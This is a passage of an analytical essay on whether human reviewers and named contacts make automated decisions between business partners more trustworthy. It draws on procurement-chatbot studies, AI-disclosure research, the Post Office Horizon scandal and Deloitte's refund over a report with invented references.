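The case for human intervention is that it protects a retailer that can't inspect the carrier's system. A human contact who can reverse a decision by a stated deadline limits the retailer's possible losses. The contact also gives the retailer a way to be heard, and people tend to trust a partner who hears them out.

The first step is mostly right, although a partner can learn something about a system without inspecting its internals, for example from error rates or an independent assessor's report.

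Human intervention can reduce a retailer's losses even if it doesn't change the retailer's opinion of the carrier. Suppose a faulty update wrongly cancels 50 of the retailer's orders an hour, and each cancellation costs the retailer €30. If nobody notices until the end of a ten-hour day, the retailer loses €15,000. If its staff notice after an hour and the carrier's contact stops the cancellations an hour later, it loses €3,000, which is four fifths less.

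A contact helps only if the retailer notices the fault. After the first wrongful suspension, its staff saw "cancelled, no courier available", the same message they would see when couriers really were scarce, so they had no reason to call anyone. A contact is much more useful if staff can also see in the status message that the software suspended a courier and how many orders this affected.

The third step is the only one that leads to trust, and it is the hardest to test.

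### Whether detailed contracts drive out trust

Asking for a named contact and a deadline could signal distrust, and the other firm could respond in kind. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) uses survey data on firms that bought information services. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to rely more on relational governance, meaning trust and shared habits such as exchanging information freely. Using both was associated with better performance.

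A contract makes expectations clear but can't cover everything, so the partners need goodwill for the rest. For instance, a clause about the contact person would settle who reopens an order, but not whether the carrier warns the retailer about a problem the contract doesn't mention.

The finding is some evidence that the retailer wouldn't offend the carrier by asking for a contact, but it doesn't show that the contact would create trust. Firms that already get along may find it easier to agree on a detailed contract, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether the good relationship or the contract came first. The data are also more than twenty years old and concern services that people bought from people.

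### Being heard

Chen, Lewis and Liyanage provide more recent evidence on fairness in *Buyer fairness and supplier trust*, which combines a survey with a case study. They define a supplier's trust as its belief that the buyer has good intentions and cares about the supplier's interests. Their account of fair process includes having a say, consistent procedures, open communication and respect.

Among suppliers that depended heavily on the buyer, fair process and fair outcomes were each associated with more trust, regardless of the other. Among less dependent suppliers, each had a stronger effect when the other was also high. A contact who listens politely but never changes a decision may therefore do little to gain the trust of a partner with many other customers. The study isn't about AI, and it measures fair process as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of a named contact.

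*Why responsible AI fails without fair perception* (Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, 2026) reports a survey on AI covering 218 Chinese firms. Responsible use of AI was linked to competitive advantage, but only through whether decisions seemed fair. The direct link was no longer significant after accounting for fair outcomes and fair procedures. In more fragmented supply chains, the role of fair outcomes weakened, but that of fair procedures did not. This makes sense because a firm several steps away can rarely judge whether it got a fair share, but may be able to see whether the same rules apply to everyone.

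The survey measured competitive advantage rather than trust, and responsible AI covers much more than human intervention. The survey also raises a problem for the named contact, because partners may value consistent rules, and a contact who reinstates orders for whoever phones first makes the process less consistent. The carrier could reduce this problem by publishing its contact's grounds for reversing a decision and applying them to partners who didn't call.

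The right to change the software's answers may also help. It did when Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' test results. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

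The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed before they would choose the model. With no control, 47% chose it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust its output by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively.

These participants weren't business partners, and they adjusted the forecasts themselves. The retailer would have to ask somebody at the carrier, which gives it less control. A closer equivalent would be to let the retailer mark, say, ten orders a day that the software may not cancel. In the second experiment, being allowed to adjust forecasts by two percentiles was about as popular as being allowed to adjust them by ten, so a firm might win its partners' acceptance with a right to intervene that is too small to protect them.

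### Suppliers facing an automated buyer

Ruomeng Cui, Meng Li and Shichen Zhang tested how real suppliers respond to software. For *AI and Procurement*, they worked with a company that bought car accessories on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform in China. Suppliers received price requests from a man, a woman or a chatbot. In one part of the experiment, the buyer also told them that an algorithm had helped to select the supplier. Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence* reports the average discounts, with just under 4,000 quotes in the first part:

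| Buyer | Price request only | With the message about the algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot | 18.01% | 22.57% |
| Woman | 19.15% | 18.76% |
| Man | 20.96% | 21.04% |

The plain chatbot got the worst prices, which Cui attributes to people's dislike of machines and their assumption that a simple bot doesn't know the market or make decisions. The chatbot with the message got the best prices, although the researchers had not added a person who could intervene.

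A supplier may quote a low price for fear of losing the order to a competitor rather than out of trust. Suppliers read in the message that the algorithm looked for the lowest market prices, so competition is probably the better explanation. But the experiment suggests that suppliers care whether the party asking can make decisions. A human contact who has to refer every question to a manager may make as poor an impression as the plain chatbot.

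Walmart let a chatbot negotiate with suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), which a Walmart executive co-wrote, the company's Canadian business invited about 100 small suppliers, such as those providing shopping carts and fleet services. Of the 89 that took part, 64% reached a deal, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and got more time to pay. In return, it offered suppliers 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract, which it could previously do immediately.

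That notice period reduces a supplier's exposure to Walmart whether a person or a chatbot agreed to it. People set the chatbot's limits and scenarios beforehand, so they were in command of the system, but the suppliers dealt with software.

Suppliers' opinions of the chatbot are harder to establish. Harvard Business Review reports that, among interviewed suppliers that had reached a deal, 83% found the system easy to use and liked being able to make a counteroffer and think at their own pace. If Walmart interviewed every supplier that reached a deal, that is about 47 suppliers, or just over half of those that took part. Several still wanted to negotiate face to face. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* mentions a report that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.

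Supply chain executives who had only heard of such negotiations were less keen. In Indago's panel survey *Negotiating with a Chatbot*, half the respondents said they would take a negative view of a customer's invitation to negotiate with a chatbot. The panel may be small, since Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) reports that an earlier survey of it had 22 respondents. Ease of use and preference are also different from trust, because a supplier can enjoy negotiating at its own pace with a customer it wouldn't trust to pay on time.

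*Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators, in which participants played a supplier and a chatbot acted as the buyer. Participants trusted the chatbot more, and were keener to deal with it again, if the researchers had instructed it to collaborate. Trust therefore varied a good deal with the chatbot's manner, with no human reviewer involved. A competitive chatbot, however, got larger discounts, better payment terms and a quicker deal, so a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings has a reason to choose it.

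A human reviewer who checks the software for errors may also do little to reassure suppliers who doubt the buyer's motives. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes that suppliers trying to win a new customer often suspect that automated negotiations exist only to push down the current supplier's price.

Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk, a shipping company, while Walmart lets software agree on some replenishment terms without human approval. Comparing suppliers' trust in the two companies would reveal little about the effect of human approval, because the companies differ in many other ways.

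A large buyer could run a better test by giving a random half of its small suppliers a named contact who can reverse the software's decisions. After six months, it could ask all the suppliers to take a risk that the contact doesn't protect them from, such as holding extra stock without a guaranteed order. If suppliers with a contact agreed more often, that would be evidence of trust.

### Telling partners that a person checked

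A reviewer can reassure a partner only if the partner knows about the review, and mentioning it reveals that AI did part of the work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in thirteen experiments that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. The effect also appeared for organisations such as investment funds.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell with gentler wording, including a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output.

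This is the most direct evidence against the idea that mentioning a reviewer builds trust, but it has two limits. The comparison was with saying nothing about AI, so mentioning the review may still have softened the effect of disclosing AI use. The statement also gave the reader no right to do anything. A contact whom the retailer can call, and who must act within an hour, offers more than a statement that a review took place.

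Most participants weren't business partners either. They included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors (Schilke and Reimann, 2025, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*). Unlike the retailer judging its carrier, they didn't have years of deliveries and invoices to go by.

In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use made people's work seem less typical and made them seem less committed and less authentic. In one illustration, a human resources manager says that ChatGPT helped her shortlist candidates, and her colleagues suspect her of avoiding her own judgment. If this explanation is right, disclosure should reduce trust only slightly for route planning, where few people expect human effort, and more for a letter telling a courier why the carrier has ended a contract.

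Keeping quiet about the use of AI is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed it than when people disclosed it themselves. A carrier that expects its partners to find out through an audit or a complaint should tell them first.

### Branch operators and the Horizon system

Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but it is one of the clearest examples of what happens to a business partner that can't contest a system's figures. Britain's state-owned Post Office began introducing the software, supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed operators ran most branches under contract. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office generally held the operator responsible and demanded the difference.

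There was no shortage of people who could have stepped in.

| Possible check | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the branch accounts | The operator, in name | The system offered ways to settle a shortfall but no way to dispute it |
| The helpline | Post Office | Lee Castleton, an operator in Bridlington, called 91 times about his shortfalls; the Post Office sued him and won |
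| Detailed transaction records | Fujitsu, at the Post Office's request | The Post Office paid extra above a yearly limit, and in many prosecutions did not obtain the records |
| Corrections to branch data | Fujitsu | Its staff could change the data without the operator knowing, which the Post Office denied for years |
| Outside investigation | Second Sight, forensic accountants hired in 2012 | They raised concerns in 2013, and the Post Office ended their work in 2015 |

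Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the operators didn't have access to most of that evidence. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office settled with 555 operators for about £58 million. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a consequence of the false shortfalls.

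There was human review at several points, but the Post Office or its supplier ran nearly all of it, and the Post Office was also the party claiming the money. Operators needed a reviewer who had to answer within a fixed time, could see Fujitsu's records, and had the authority to suspend the debt while checking. Such a reviewer would have limited the operators' exposure. Whether operators would also have trusted the Post Office more would probably have depended on how often the reviewer found in their favour when they were right.

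Many operators paid the early shortfalls from their own savings. Their contracts, and often their homes and shops, depended on the Post Office, so they had little choice but to cooperate. Their payments therefore don't show that they trusted the figures.

### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for an assurance review of a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025.

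Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, read the report and noticed that it credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. The report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte delivered a corrected version, which the department published in October, with 127 references instead of 141. In it, Deloitte disclosed for the first time that the team had used a generative AI model. Deloitte did not publicly blame the model for the errors, though such systems typically invent references. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

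Deloitte's staff could have stopped the report by checking its references before delivery, and the department's staff could have done the same before publication. What each side checked isn't public. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes and no special expertise, so lack of ability probably didn't cause the failure. Each side may have assumed that the other had checked, or that a well-known firm's name on the cover made checking unnecessary.

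The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the false references make the findings harder to verify, so readers have to take it on trust. Barbara Pocock, a Green senator, wanted the whole fee back.

The refund shows that the department could hold Deloitte at least partly to account, but it is much weaker evidence that trust survived. Research on other failures suggests that repairing trust depends on which responses are combined. *Resolution tactics of supplier-induced disruptions* (2026) reports two experiments in which 553 purchasing managers judged invented cases where a supplier had caused a disruption. Three combinations of responses repaired trust, and four failed. None of the cases involved AI, but a firm that refunds part of a fee shouldn't assume that it has restored trust.

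### Trust that a reviewer has not earned

Human intervention can also make partners trust each other too much. Suppose the carrier's software wrongly cancels 200 of the retailer's urgent orders a month, at a cost of €60 each, or €12,000 in total. If a second carrier would stand by and deliver all of them for €5,000 a month, the retailer would pay for it.

The carrier then announces that a dispatcher reviews every cancellation. The retailer assumes that the dispatcher catches 90% of the mistakes, which would leave a loss of only €1,200, and ends the standby contract. If the dispatcher actually catches 30%, the retailer loses €8,400 a month, which is €3,400 more than it was paying for the standby carrier. The review prevents 60 bad cancellations, but the retailer is worse off because it dropped a better precaution.

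On these figures, the retailer should drop the standby carrier only if the dispatcher catches more than about 58% of the mistakes. Many reviewers in experiments did worse than that, so the retailer needs to see the dispatcher's measured catch rate before it relies on the review.

Some partners may also be reluctant to ask what a human reviewer can do. Chen and colleagues argue that suppliers that depend on a buyer are motivated to believe in its good intentions, and interpret ambiguous behaviour accordingly. Such a supplier might take a delay in renewing its contract as a sign that the buyer is being careful. A small carrier that gets most of its income from one retailer could likewise take a named contact as proof of goodwill, without ever finding out whether the contact can reverse a decision. Given the finding that people settle for very little control, a reviewer with no real authority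 may gain the most trust from the partners who most need someone able to reverse decisions.

This doesn't mean firms should do without reviewers. The carrier can tell the retailer how many planted errors its dispatchers caught, how many decisions the contact reversed in the last quarter, and how long each reversal took. The retailer can call the contact about a test order to check that the carrier keeps its promise. If the figures are poor, the retailer keeps its standby carrier.

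These measures give the retailer assurance, which is enough for most purposes. Trust in the stricter sense probably depends more on what the carrier does when no check forces it to act. If its staff report, at their own expense, a batch of wrongly cancelled orders that the retailer would never have noticed, the retailer learns something about the carrier that it could not learn from having a right of reversal.
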